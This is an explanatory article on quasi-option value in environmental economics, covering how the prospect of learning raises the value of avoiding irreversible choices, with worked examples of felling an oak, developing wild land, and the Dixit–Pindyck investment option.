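# Quasi-option value: how expected learning changes the value of avoiding irreversible actions

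## Irreversible choices, uncertainty and the value of information

Quasi-option value, a concept from environmental economics, is the expected gain from learning something before a later decision, given that one has not yet taken an irreversible action. An action is irreversible if it removes some later choices for good or makes them too costly to recover. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed the idea in 1974 for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. It applies to any choice that a person cannot take back and about which people will later learn more. Economists have since applied it to factories, farmland and greenhouse gases, and research on AI agents that keep their options open raises related questions.

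A homeowner deciding whether to fell an old oak faces this kind of choice. The oak stands close to the house, and the owner thinks its roots are equally likely to be sound or rotten. A contractor working next door offers to fell it today for £250 less than the usual price. A tree surveyor is coming next week, and the owner could wait for the survey and then fell the oak at the usual price. Felling it is irreversible. Suppose that a sound oak is worth £1,000 to the owner over the coming years, that a rotten one left standing will do £600 of damage to the roof, and that the benefits of felling next week would just cover the cost, for a net value of zero. Felling today is then worth £250.

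### The two-period problem

Economists reduce such cases to four steps. The owner makes a first choice, x₁. A signal, s, arrives, here the surveyor's verdict. The owner makes a second choice, x₂, from whatever the first has left open. Then the outcome follows, and it depends on both choices and on some fact about the world, z, that the owner does not control. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, write the problem in a form close to this:

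choose x₁ to maximise B₁(x₁) + E[ max over x₂ in C(x₁) of E( B₂(x₁, x₂, z) given s ) ]

B₁ is the immediate benefit (the £250, if the owner fells today), B₂ is the later benefit, and E stands for an expected value, which the next part explains. C(x₁) is the set of second choices that remain after the first. Working from the inside out, we find the best second choice still available for each verdict the surveyor might give, average over the verdicts, and finally compare the first choices.

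Irreversibility enters only through C. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) gives the simplest version, where 0 means holding off and 1 means going ahead. Holding off today leaves both 0 and 1 available tomorrow, while going ahead leaves only 1. Narain and colleagues say a problem has no irreversibility if the first choice does not limit the second.

The same idea can be used to compare first choices less stark than felling a tree. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls one choice more "options-preserving" than another if it leaves open every later choice the other does, and perhaps more. This definition cannot rank two choices if each leaves open something the other does not. A looser definition, which Graham-Tomasi takes from the economists Jones and Ostroy, counts the positions a person can still reach at a given cost. It suits the many cases where people can undo part of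 the damage. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of farmers clearing a primary forest. A secondary forest may grow back that looks much the same but has a different ecology. Spending can also be irreversible, as when a firm buys equipment that has only one use.

### Beliefs, updating and expected value

In this literature, a belief assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and the probabilities add up to one. The expected value of an act is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells a 1931 example from the Polish logician Hosiasson, in which a photographer who needs fine weather is deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday. The photographer multiplies the gain from going if it is fine and the loss if it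 rains by their probabilities, then compares the total with the value of staying at home. Leaving the oak alone has an expected value of ½ × £1,000 − ½ × £600, or £200.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. Suppose the surveyor is right three times out of four, whether the tree is sound or rotten. Out of eighty such oaks, forty sound and forty rotten, the surveyor will pass thirty of the sound ones and, by mistake, ten of the rotten ones. Thirty of the forty oaks that pass are sound, so a pass should raise the owner's probability of a sound tree from one half to three quarters. A fail should lower it to one quarter. The two verdicts are equally likely, so the average of the two new probabilities is one half, the same as before the survey. For any Bayesian learner, the expected probability after new evidence equals the probability before it. The owner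 can therefore expect the survey to change the probability, but the average change is zero, so the case for waiting does not depend on expecting good news.

### The value of information

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, measures the value of a signal as the expected payoff from seeing it and then choosing the best action, minus the best expected payoff without it. For now, the calculation ignores the contractor's discount and assumes that the surveyor never errs. Each cell below is a payoff multiplied by its column's probability.

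| | Oak sound (½) | Oak rotten (½) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it standing | £500 | −£300 | £200 |
| Fell it next week | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Best in each column | £500 | £0 | £500 |

Without a survey, the owner has to pick one row for all columns, and the better row gives £200. With a survey, the owner can pick a row separately for each column, which gives £500, so the survey is worth £300. In Liang's simpler example, a person guesses which of two equally likely states holds, wins 1 for a correct guess, and sees a signal that is right with probability q. The signal is worth q − ½, which ranges from 0 when it is no better than a coin toss to ½ when it is always right.

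The table also shows why free information cannot have a negative value. Choosing the best row is one way of choosing a cell from every column, so choosing the best cell in every column must do at least as well. The argument works for any number of acts and possible findings. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1967, and philosophers call it Good's theorem. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, explains that a person who decides now gets the maximum of an average, while one who learns first gets the average of the maxima. The gain is zero when the same act is best whatever the finding, because learning would not change the choice. Torsell finds earlier versions of the result in Hosiasson's 1931 paper, in an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, and in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

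In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the theorem's conditions. The information must be free, and getting it must not change the world in any way that matters or change which acts are available afterwards. The person must also be certain that they will update correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms illustrates a failure with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check, which used it up. Schwarz adds a case where every act remains available but one loses its point. Someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography first reads a plot summary, which spoils the novel.

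Another limit applies to people who hold a range of probabilities because they cannot settle on one. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to them under the plausible decision rules on offer. This matters in practice because, according to the OECD, nobody has much idea of the probabilities of some outcomes of global warming.

Felling the oak today is irreversible, so it shrinks the owner's table to a single row. Each column then has only one cell, and the survey is worth nothing. If the tree is still standing, the survey is worth £300 to the same owner, and that £300 is the quasi-option value of leaving the oak alone for a week.

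### Better and worse signals

Real surveyors make mistakes. If the surveyor is again right three times out of four, leaving the oak after a pass has an expected value of ¾ × £1,000 − ¼ × £600 = £600. After a fail, leaving it has an expected value of −£200, so the owner fells the tree and gets zero. The average is £300, which is £100 more than without the survey, so the survey is worth £100.

Now suppose that the owner hears the verdict only through a neighbour, who reverses it one time in four. Statisticians call the neighbour's message a garbling of the surveyor's, meaning the original signal plus noise that is unrelated to the tree. The message is right about the roots five times in eight. After "sound" the owner leaves the oak, and after "rotten" leaving and felling it are equally good. The message has no value to this owner, even though it carries some information about the roots, because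 it never gives a reason to change the original plan.

A garbled signal cannot be worth more than the original to anyone, because whoever has the original could add the noise themselves. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that the converse also holds. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the result as an equivalence between three conditions: the first signal is a garbling of the second; every strategy that a person could carry out with the first is also possible with the second; and every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever their starting beliefs and whatever is at stake, does at least as well with the second. When these conditions hold, the second signal is more informative than the first.

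Many pairs of signals fail the strict requirement that every decision-maker agree on which is better. In an exercise by Liang with three possible states, a person prefers one signal under one set of payoffs and the other under another. Even when one signal is more informative, it can be no more useful in a particular problem. Two independent surveys are more informative than one, since a person with two could ignore the second. But in Liang's guessing game, where each signal is right three times in four, the second adds nothing. If it agrees with the first, the guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, both answers are equally likely, so changing the guess doesn't help. For the owner of the oak, whose possible gain and loss are unequal, the second survey is worth another £37.50.

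With the contractor's £250 back in the picture, the quality of the coming signal decides what the owner should do today.

| Signal due next week | Expected value of leaving the oak today | Better first choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | £200 | Fell |
| The neighbour's garbled version | £200 | Fell |
| One survey, right three times in four | £300 | Leave |
| Two such surveys, independent | £337.50 | Leave |
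| A survey that is never wrong | £500 | Leave |

A better signal strengthens the case for leaving the tree. Graham-Tomasi similarly argues that the mere prospect of better research on the value of tropical forests is a reason to conserve more of them now, even though the research may find that they are worth less than people thought. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein used Blackwell's ordering to test whether this holds in general, and found that it requires further conditions.

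### Where the idea came from

The phrase "option value" is ten years older than the theory of irreversible choice, and it first meant something else. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, considered a privately owned park with a unique resource, such as the giant trees of Sequoia National Park. In Reiling and Anderson's (1980) account of the argument, in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, the owner charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay and still cannot cover the costs, so on ordinary efficiency grounds the park should close. Weisbrod objected that other people, including some who will never come, would pay something to keep the possibility of a visit, and that the owner cannot charge them. He expected this demand to matter where people buy a good rarely and unpredictably, and where restarting production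 is expensive. The economist Millard Long replied in 1967 that option value was "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus", the gap between what buyers would pay and what they do pay. Weisbrod's value does not depend on learning. Later work traced it to risk aversion, and the OECD notes that it can be positive or negative.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began with Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated a matter of probability as if it were certain. Their decision-maker is risk-neutral, caring only about expected value, and the extra value of preservation comes entirely from the chance to learn. Henry reached a similar result the same year in two papers, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) and another that named the "irreversibility effect". Using "option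 value" for more than one concept soon caused trouble, and by 1980 Reiling and Anderson were asking economists to keep the term for Weisbrod's concept and find other names for the rest.

Economists have disagreed since then about how large the value of waiting to learn is, and even about which quantity to measure. The survey that never errs is worth £300 to an owner who has left the oak standing. But it raises the value of the whole problem by only £250, from £250 to £500, because without a survey the owner would have taken the contractor's offer. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, proved that these two amounts are distinct in general. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, argued that the early models hid the differences between rival definitions because they allowed only all-or-nothing choices. A second dispute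 is over when the prospect of learning changes the first choice. With a discount of £600, for example, the owner would fell the oak today however good the surveyor was. A third is over whether flexibility and learning are one incentive or two, since an owner who leaves the oak standing can still fell it next week even if the surveyor never comes.

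## A tract of wild land: the Arrow–Fisher–Henry result

The owner of the oak faces a small version of the problem that Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, set out in 1974. A planner responsible for a tract of wild land can develop some or all of it now, for example by clearing it for farms, or wait and develop it in a later period, but can never restore developed land. The planner knows what development would bring in the first period but not what it would bring after that. The chance of learning more before the later decision strengthens the case for waiting.

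### The model

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) give a clear version of the model in *Option Value*. The planner develops a share d₁ of the tract now and a share d₂ later. Neither share can be negative, and together they cannot exceed 1. Development is irreversible because a negative d₂ would mean restoring land, which the model rules out.

B₁, B₂ and z mean what they did for the oak, except that the later benefit now depends on the total share developed, d₁ + d₂. Both benefits include whatever the remaining wild land provides. If the planner will learn nothing about z before choosing d₂, the expected value of a first choice d₁ is

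V*(d₁) = B₁(d₁) + max over d₂ of E[ B₂(d₁ + d₂, z) ]

If the planner will know z by then, it is

V̂(d₁) = B₁(d₁) + E[ max over d₂ of B₂(d₁ + d₂, z) ]

The formulas differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. Quasi-option value is the resulting difference in value when the whole tract is still wild, V̂(0) − V*(0). Because development can't be undone, learning z after the whole tract is developed is useless, so V̂(1) and V*(1) are equal.

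Fisher and Hanemann assume that the planner learns by waiting, finding out z whatever happens to the land in the first period. They think this suits wild land because the uncertainty is largely about what the land will be worth if it stays wild. For example, a plant that grows there may turn out to have medicinal uses, which people can discover by studying the plant without clearing its habitat.

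### A worked example

Suppose that developing the whole tract pays 5 in the first period and then either 40 or −30 in the later period, with equal probability. The figures are in millions of pounds at today's value, measured relative to leaving the land wild, which therefore counts as 0. A development that makes money can still count as −30. For example, it could earn 50 when the wild land would have been worth 80 because researchers had found a valuable plant there. The 40 could come from the same earnings of 50 if the wild land would have been worth only 10.

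| First choice | Expected value without learning | Expected value with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 5 + ½ × 40 − ½ × 30 = 10 | 10 |
| Wait | Develop later anyway: ½ × 40 − ½ × 30 = 5 | Develop later only if it pays 40: ½ × 40 + ½ × 0 = 20 |

A planner who will learn nothing should develop now, because developing is worth 10 and waiting, which only gives up the first payment, is worth 5. A planner who will learn which payoff is coming should wait, because waiting is then worth 20. Quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, 20 − 5 = 15. All of it comes from the bad case, where learning avoids a loss of 30 that has a probability of one half. In the good case, the planner who waits collects the 40 with or without learning.

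Quasi-option value equals the avoided loss only if the land is worth developing on average. Suppose the bad outcome were −50. Later development would then have an expected value of −5, so a planner who waited without learning would never develop and would get 0. Waiting with learning would still be worth 20, which is the gain of 40 multiplied by its probability of one half, so quasi-option value would be 20. For any pair of outcomes like these, quasi-option value is the smaller of the probability-weighted loss that learning avoids and the probability-weighted gain that it captures. If both outcomes were good, say 40 and 10, there would be no loss to avoid and quasi-option value would be zero.

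Learning matters to the first choice only because development is irreversible. If the planner could restore the land later at no cost, developing now would be worth 5 + 20 = 25 with learning and 10 without it. Learning would then add 15 to both choices and give no reason to prefer waiting. Irreversibility without learning has no effect either, since the planner in the left-hand column develops at once. The OECD makes the same point about ignorance in general, that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

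The general result follows from Good's theorem. V̂(0) is never below V*(0), while V̂(1) and V*(1) are the same. If the planner must develop everything or nothing, the prospect of learning can therefore move the choice only towards developing nothing. This is the irreversibility effect in its simplest setting. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the payoffs could equally be in units of satisfaction, so the result also covers planners who dislike risk.

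### When it is right to develop

If the first payoff rises from 5 to 20 and nothing else changes, developing now is worth 20 + 5 = 25. Waiting with learning is still worth 20, so the planner should develop at once, even though they will regret it half the time. Quasi-option value is still 15, because it depends only on the later payoffs.

Developing now is the better choice only if the first payoff exceeds 15, which is exactly the quasi-option value. Economists therefore sometimes describe this value as a shadow tax on development. A planner who ignores the prospect of learning compares 10 with 5 and develops. A charge of 15 on developing now would change the comparison to −5 against 5, and the planner would wait. With the higher first payoff, the comparison after the charge would be 10 against 5, and the planner would rightly develop. Arrow and Fisher similarly wrote that "the effect of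 irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the planner then weighs against the costs in the usual way.

### Why the answer is all or nothing

The planner in the example never does better by developing part of the tract than by developing all or none of it, because each payoff is proportional to the area developed. For any first-period share d₁, the expected value with learning is 5d₁ from the first period, plus ½ × 40 because the planner will develop the rest if the news is good, minus ½ × 30d₁ because the developed part can't be restored if the news is bad. The total is 20 − 10d₁, so developing half the tract gives 15, while developing none gives 20. If the first-period payoff were 20 instead of 5, the total would be 20 + 5d₁, and developing the whole tract at once would be best. With a first-period payoff of exactly 15, the total is 20 for any share.

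Real tracts have better and worse sites. Suppose a planner builds on the best sites first, and the first-period benefit is 20d₁ − 15d₁², which is still 5 for the whole tract. Without learning, the best first share is two thirds, where one more hectare adds nothing in the first period. With learning, the first-period benefit of each extra hectare must also cover its share of the 15, so the planner should stop at one sixth. In this case, the prospect of learning reduces early development but doesn't rule it out.

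Graham-Tomasi proves a similar result for nonlinear benefits when the later information is perfect. Graham-Tomasi also argues that the early models hid, among other differences, the one between the charge per unit of land and the total gain from learning. The two can be equal when the tract has size one and the planner develops all of it or none. Graham-Tomasi therefore proposed calling the charge a "quasi-option tax".

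### The dispute over the sign

In 1984 the economist A. Myrick Freeman argued that quasi-option value could be negative. In *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied that Freeman had instead measured the net benefit of preservation, V̂(0) − V̂(1), which is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of developing now. This difference is negative whenever developing now is the right choice. In the example with a first payoff of 20, it is 20 − 25 = −5, while quasi-option value is 15.

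The net benefit of preservation with learning equals the net benefit without learning plus quasi-option value, which is 15 in both cases here. In the case just given, the net benefit is 5 − 25 = −20 without learning and −20 + 15 = −5 with it. With the original first payoff of 5, the net benefit is 5 − 10 = −5 without learning and −5 + 15 = 10 with it.

Fisher and Hanemann read Freeman as also doubting that the prospect of learning strengthens the case for postponement. The sum also resolves that doubt, because quasi-option value is never negative here, so ignoring it can only make preservation look worse than it is. Their reply is convincing on both points as long as the planner learns by waiting. Freeman was right, though, that someone deciding what to do with the land needs to know the net benefit, which can be positive or negative.

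Freeman's argument was stronger for learning by acting, where the planner discovers the payoff only by developing some of the land. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that the Arrow–Fisher conclusions do not hold in such cases. Freeman relied on that case in a conference paper that appears in Smith, Desvousges and Freeman's *Valuing Changes in Hazardous Waste Risks* (1985), and concluded that quasi-option value was "not a one-sided argument in favor of slower development".

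### Quasi-option value and the value of information

In 1980 Jon Conrad proposed that quasi-option value was simply the expected value of information, which decision theorists already knew how to calculate. His numerical example seemed to support this, but Graham-Tomasi later explained that it did so because Conrad had implicitly assumed the planner would leave the land wild in the first period with or without learning. Hanemann's correction was that quasi-option value is the value of information on the condition that the planner has not developed the land. As with the oak, learning can add less than this to the value of the whole decision, because a planner who expected no news might have developed the land.

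Changing only the first payoff in the wild-land example shows how much the two can differ. A first payoff of −5 might represent a site where construction costs exceed the early income.

| First payoff | Best first choice without learning | Best first choice with learning | Quasi-option value | Value of information in the whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | Wait (5) | Wait (20) | 15 | 15 |
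| 5 | Develop (10) | Wait (20) | 15 | 10 |
| 20 | Develop (25) | Develop (25) | 15 | 0 |

The top row is the kind of case Conrad used. In the other rows, information is worth less than quasi-option value. When the choice is all or nothing, quasi-option value is always at least as large as the value of information. Hanemann adds that some of these conclusions need to change if the planner can develop only part of the land.

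The distinction matters when the planner can learn about the land only by paying for a study. Suppose the study costs 12. With a first payoff of 5, the planner could develop now and expect 10, or pay for the study, wait, and expect 20 − 12 = 8. The study is not worth buying, even though it costs less than the quasi-option value of 15. The most the planner should pay is 10, the value of information in the whole problem. If a university is going to do the study anyway, the planner should wait for it.

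Economists who study business investment use another measure, which Traeger calls the Dixit–Pindyck option value. It compares the value of being free to invest now or later with the value of having to decide now or never.

### A correction to a flawed calculation

Cost-benefit analysts often replace an uncertain future payoff with its average. For the wild land, this makes the later payoff 5, so developing now appears to be worth 10 and waiting 5. The figure for waiting is too low, because a planner who waits and learns would not develop if the payoff were −30. The correct value is 15 higher, or 20.

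An analyst who has worked through the later decision correctly already values waiting at 20, which includes the 15. Adding the 15 again gives 35. With a first payoff of 20, that analyst would compare 35 with 25 for developing and leave the land wild, although developing is the better choice. The same error would lead to the wrong choice for any first payoff between 15 and 30.

An analyst therefore can't estimate quasi-option value separately and add it to the value of visits, as they can with existence value, the benefit people get from knowing that a wild place exists. Freeman described quasi-option value as a product of a properly structured decision analysis "rather than as an input to the analysis", and Fisher and Hanemann agreed. An analyst can report it to show how much the prospect of learning matters, but the decision doesn't require it, because the analysis needed to calculate it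 already takes learning into account.

### Estimates for land and forests

An analyst estimating quasi-option value needs a range of possible later payoffs, their probabilities, and a date by which people will know more. Fisher and Hanemann tried this with teosinte, a perennial wild relative of corn that grows in the remote mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Plant breeders hoped to use it to produce a perennial corn. Fisher and Hanemann asked what it would be worth to keep such land wild, treating the reduction in the cost of growing corn as unknown. In the best case, the lowest price at which American farmers would supply any corn would fall from $1.97 to $1.25 a bushel, a benefit of $6.82 billion a year. They put the probability of any benefit at one quarter.

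They assumed that development had a maximum benefit of $7 billion and a 90 per cent chance of some gain. The expected later benefits were then $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation, and quasi-option value was $0.328 billion. On these figures, the planner should leave the tract alone unless the first-period benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion, even though development is expected to be about four times as valuable later.

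The supply and demand curves are simplified from ones that other economists had estimated from data. The probabilities and the development benefits are assumptions, so the calculation is more an illustration of the method than an estimate of the land's value. Fisher and Hanemann also admit to "cheating", because botanists had already found the grass. They suggest that a more direct approach would be to ask planners in a survey what they would pay for information about the land, on condition that they do not develop it first.

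Albers, Fisher and Hanemann (1995), in *Valuation and Management of Tropical Forests*, used richer data on Khao Yai National Park in Thailand, which covers about 2,200 square kilometres. They allowed three land uses. Preservation includes tourism and light gathering of forest products. An intermediate use combines small, temporary farm plots with heavier gathering. Development means permanent farms and eucalyptus plantations. Preserved land can be put to any use in the next period, land in intermediate use can stay there or be developed, and developed land must stay developed.

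Preservation leaves more later choices open than the intermediate use does, but it does not always gain more from learning, as Albers and colleagues show with a small example. Two states of the world are equally likely. One later use pays 5 in the first state and 15 in the second, and another pays 10 and 12. Without learning, the better average is 11. With learning, the planner picks the better use in each state, getting 10 or 15, and averages 12.5, so learning is worth 1.5. A third use that pays 9 or 14 has the best average, 11.5, but is not the best use in either state, so a planner who learns still averages 12.5. Adding it cuts the value of learning from 1.5 to 1, because it helps only a planner who has to choose without knowing the state.

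For the park, Albers and colleagues compared a manager who replaces uncertain later benefits with their averages and one who expects to learn, at the start of each period, what each use will yield in that period. The model has three twelve-year periods, each the length of a eucalyptus investment cycle, and a discount rate of 10 per cent. Only the later benefits of preservation are uncertain. They are high if the park keeps a viable population of Asian elephants and low if tourism declines. The probability of the high value is one half in the second period and one quarter in the third.

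The managers treat most of the land alike. Both develop a degraded strip along the edges of the park, where farmers have already moved in, preserve a forested band of 975 square kilometres inside it, and put a small area outside the park to intermediate use. The manager who uses averages develops the central 1,043 square kilometres, which halves the preserved area, while the one who expects to learn preserves them. Quasi-option value is only 1.6 per cent of the value the second manager puts on the park, but it changes the decision because preserving and developing the central forest are close in expected value. Similarly, in the wild-land example, a quasi-option value of 15 changes the choice only if the first payoff is between 0 and 15.

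The result is sensitive to the assumptions behind it.

| Change in assumption | Manager who uses averages | Manager who expects to learn | Quasi-option value as a share of the park's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (10% discount rate) | Develops the central forest | Preserves it | 1.6% |
| No discounting | Preserves it | Preserves it | 1.8% |
| 20% discount rate | Preserves nothing | Preserves nothing | 0% |
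| Eucalyptus fails after two periods | Preserves it | Preserves it | 1.6% |

At a high discount rate, the early income from farms and plantations outweighs everything that comes later. The share falls to zero because no forest is left for the manager to learn about. If the eucalyptus plantations last only two periods, averages alone favour preservation, so an ecological judgement about soil exhaustion can matter more than how uncertainty is treated. Albers and colleagues also tried a more realistic kind of learning, in which a low value in the second period rules out a high one in the third. This raised quasi-option value by about 8 per cent but did not change the land-use plan.

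They describe their data as incomplete and present the study as an illustration. For instance, they had no survey of what people would pay to preserve Khao Yai, so they combined records of spending there with estimates from other parks. They attribute the small quasi-option value to possible outcomes that are fairly close together and to discounting, which reduces the value of whatever the manager learns about later periods. They expect larger values where the uncertainty concerns the near future or the outcomes differ more. The study also leaves out the benefits Thai forests provide to the rest of the world by storing carbon and sheltering species. Scientists' estimates of those benefits vary widely, so the authors think the figures understate both the forest's average value and the uncertainty about it.

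## An investment that can be postponed: separating flexibility from learning

A planner who leaves the wild land alone can still develop it later, and this flexibility is worth something even if the planner learns nothing in the meantime. In the example with a first payoff of 5, waiting without learning was worth 5, which quasi-option value excludes. Economists who study business investment usually count flexibility and learning together, because a firm that postpones building a factory keeps the chance to build it and also learns more about its market. Whether flexibility and learning are one incentive or two depends on how much value each has without the other.

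### Three ways to value holding off

Traeger separates flexibility from learning in the 2013 working paper and in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) by valuing the choice to postpone the investment under three assumptions about what the planner can do next.

| Assumption | What the planner can do in the second period | Value of holding off, wild land |
|---|---|---|
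| Now or never, Vⁿ(0) | Nothing, so the land stays wild | 0 |
| Later without learning, V*(0) | Develop or not, knowing only the average payoff | 5 |
| Later with learning, V̂(0) | Develop or not, knowing which payoff is coming | 20 |

Traeger calls the rise from 0 to 5 the simple option value. It is the value of being able to act later, instead of now or never, when the planner will learn nothing new. The rise from 5 to 20 is quasi-option value. Neither can be negative, because the planner can ignore an extra choice or extra news.

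A conventional cost-benefit analysis compares developing now with never developing. The difference is the project's net present value, which is 10 − 0 = 10 here, and the usual rule is to go ahead if it is positive. Traeger shows that the planner should instead develop now only if

net present value > simple option value + quasi-option value

The left side is the gain from developing now, and the right side is the gain from holding off, with learning, both measured against never developing. The rule therefore compares developing now with holding off. For the wild land, 10 is less than 5 + 15, so the planner should wait. Traeger explains that the simple option value is needed because a planner who turns a project down today, but can still carry it out tomorrow, loses only the value lost to delay and not the project's whole net present value.

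Comparing net present value with quasi-option value alone can give the wrong answer. If the first payoff were 12, the net present value of developing now would be 17, which is more than the quasi-option value of 15, but waiting would be worth 20. The shadow tax of 15 on development needed no correction because it was used in a comparison with waiting, whose value already included the 5 from later development.

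### Flexibility and learning in one table

In the fourth and last case, a planner who holds off must sign a covenant that permanently bars development, while researchers go on studying the land. The planner will learn which payoff development would have brought but will be unable to use that knowledge. The table gives the value of holding off in each case.

| | The planner will learn nothing | The planner will learn the payoff |
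|---|---|---|
| Cannot develop later | 0 | 0 |
| Can develop later | 5 | 20 |

Learning has no value to a planner who has no choice left to make, but flexibility is worth 5 even without learning, because the planner can still collect the average payoff. The remaining 15 is available only when the planner has both flexibility and learning.

This makes it hard to say how much of the 20 comes from flexibility and how much from learning. If the planner first gains the right to develop later and then the prospect of news, flexibility adds 5 and learning adds 15. In the opposite order, the news adds nothing and the right to develop later adds 20. Traeger uses the first order, so his quasi-option value is the 15 that learning adds once the planner has flexibility.

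The shares of the value due to flexibility and to learning also depend on the payoffs. With a bad outcome of −50 instead of −30, flexibility and learning are each worth nothing alone, but together they are worth 20. With two good outcomes, 40 and 10, flexibility alone is worth 25 and learning adds nothing.

### The Dixit–Pindyck option value

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) treats a chance to invest as a financial option. A call option gives its holder the right, without the obligation, to buy an asset at a fixed price. A firm that can build a factory for a known cost holds something similar, and it gives up the option when it builds. Writing V(1) for the value of acting now, the Dixit–Pindyck option value is

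max{ V(1), V̂(0) } − max{ V(1), Vⁿ(0) }

For the wild land, being free to invest now or later, with learning, is worth 20, and having to choose now or never is worth 10, so the difference is 10. Traeger's rule is to postpone the investment if this difference is positive and to apply the usual net present value rule if it is zero.

One of the book's examples is a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget per period for ever. A widget sells for 200 now. From the next period on it will sell for either 300 or 100, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 per cent per period. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), a conference paper, calculates both option values for this case. Building now is worth 600. Committing now to build next period is worth 545, because the firm pays the cost a period later but loses the first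 sale. Waiting to see the price, and building only if it is 300, is worth 773, so the firm should wait. The Dixit–Pindyck value, which compares waiting with building now, is 173. Quasi-option value, which compares waiting with committing now to build next period, is 227. The difference of about 55 is what the firm would lose by committing to build next period instead of building now.

The same paper expresses both values in terms of financial options. The Dixit–Pindyck value is an option's "time value", the amount by which the option is worth more than it would be if the holder had to use it now or never. Quasi-option value is the smaller of the values of a call option and a put option, which is the right to sell at a fixed price. In the wild-land example, the call is worth ½ × 40 = 20, the gain that learning captures, and the put is worth ½ × 30 = 15, the loss that learning avoids, so quasi-option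 value is 15.

Changing the first payoff of the wild-land example shows how differently the two values behave.

| First payoff | Net present value | Simple option value + quasi-option value | Better first choice | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 20 | Wait | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | Wait | 15 | 10 |
| 12 | 17 | 20 | Wait | 15 | 3 |
| 20 | 25 | 20 | Develop | 15 | 0 |

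In the top row, the Dixit–Pindyck value is the larger of the two. Information adds 15, and being able to develop later adds 5 even without information. The finance paper treats cases like this as evidence against Hanemann's conclusion that quasi-option value is never smaller than the value of information in the whole problem. That objection works only if the Dixit–Pindyck value counts as the value of information. If the planner can develop later with or without information, information is worth 15 in the top row, and Hanemann's bound holds.

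The finance paper raises a better objection to using quasi-option value in practice. Quasi-option value stays at 15 however much the first period pays, so it can't settle the decision by itself, and adding the simple option value to it gives the same calculation as Dixit and Pindyck's. Traeger agrees that the Dixit–Pindyck value is probably the easier decision rule, but recommends using quasi-option value and simple option value to show where the case for waiting comes from. That seems right, because an analyst who only wants to know whether to build can compare V(1) with V̂(0), but one who wants to know how much the answer depends on expected news has to separate the 5 from the 15.

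### When waiting costs too much

Delay usually involves a loss, which Traeger's second example represents with a discount factor. A project costs 1 now and will pay either 4 or 0, with equal probability, so its net present value is −1 + 2 = 1. Postponing the project multiplies both its cost and its payoff by the discount factor β, the value today of receiving 1 a period later.

Committing today to carry out the project one period later is worth β × 1 in expectation, and never carrying it out is worth 0, so the simple option value is β. An investor who learns the payoff first will go ahead only if it is 4, gaining a net 3 half the time, which is worth 1.5β today. Quasi-option value is the difference, 0.5β, which is the discounted value of avoiding a loss of 1 half the time.

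Postponing is better if 1.5β exceeds 1, which means β must be above two thirds. With β at 0.9, the two option values add up to 1.35, which exceeds the net present value of 1, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 0.35. With β at 0.6, they add up to 0.9, so the project should go ahead now. Quasi-option value is still 0.3, but the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero because nobody would use the option to postpone. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, β falls to two thirds after a little over eight years, so in this example news that takes longer to arrive is not worth waiting for.

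Traeger's first example differs only in that the good payoff is 2 instead of 4. The project then breaks even on average whether one carries it out now or later, so net present value and simple option value are both zero. Learning is the only reason to wait, and the two option values both equal 0.5β.

### The claim that the two values are the same

Fisher, Arrow's co-author, thought that this equality held in general. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) set out to prove it, and the argument appeared in a journal in 2000. Fisher's motive was practical, since equivalence would give environmental economists a "license" to use the much larger body of results on investment and financial options.

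Fisher put the wild-land benefits into Dixit and Pindyck's formula and replaced "never develop" with "develop later without learning". The option value then becomes the larger of V(1) and V̂(0), minus the larger of V(1) and V*(0). Fisher cancelled V(1) from both terms, which leaves V̂(0) − V*(0), or quasi-option value. But V(1) cancels only if the planner would make the same first choice with and without learning. In the wild-land example the first choices differ, so the option value is 20 − 10 = 10, while V̂(0) − V*(0) is 15.

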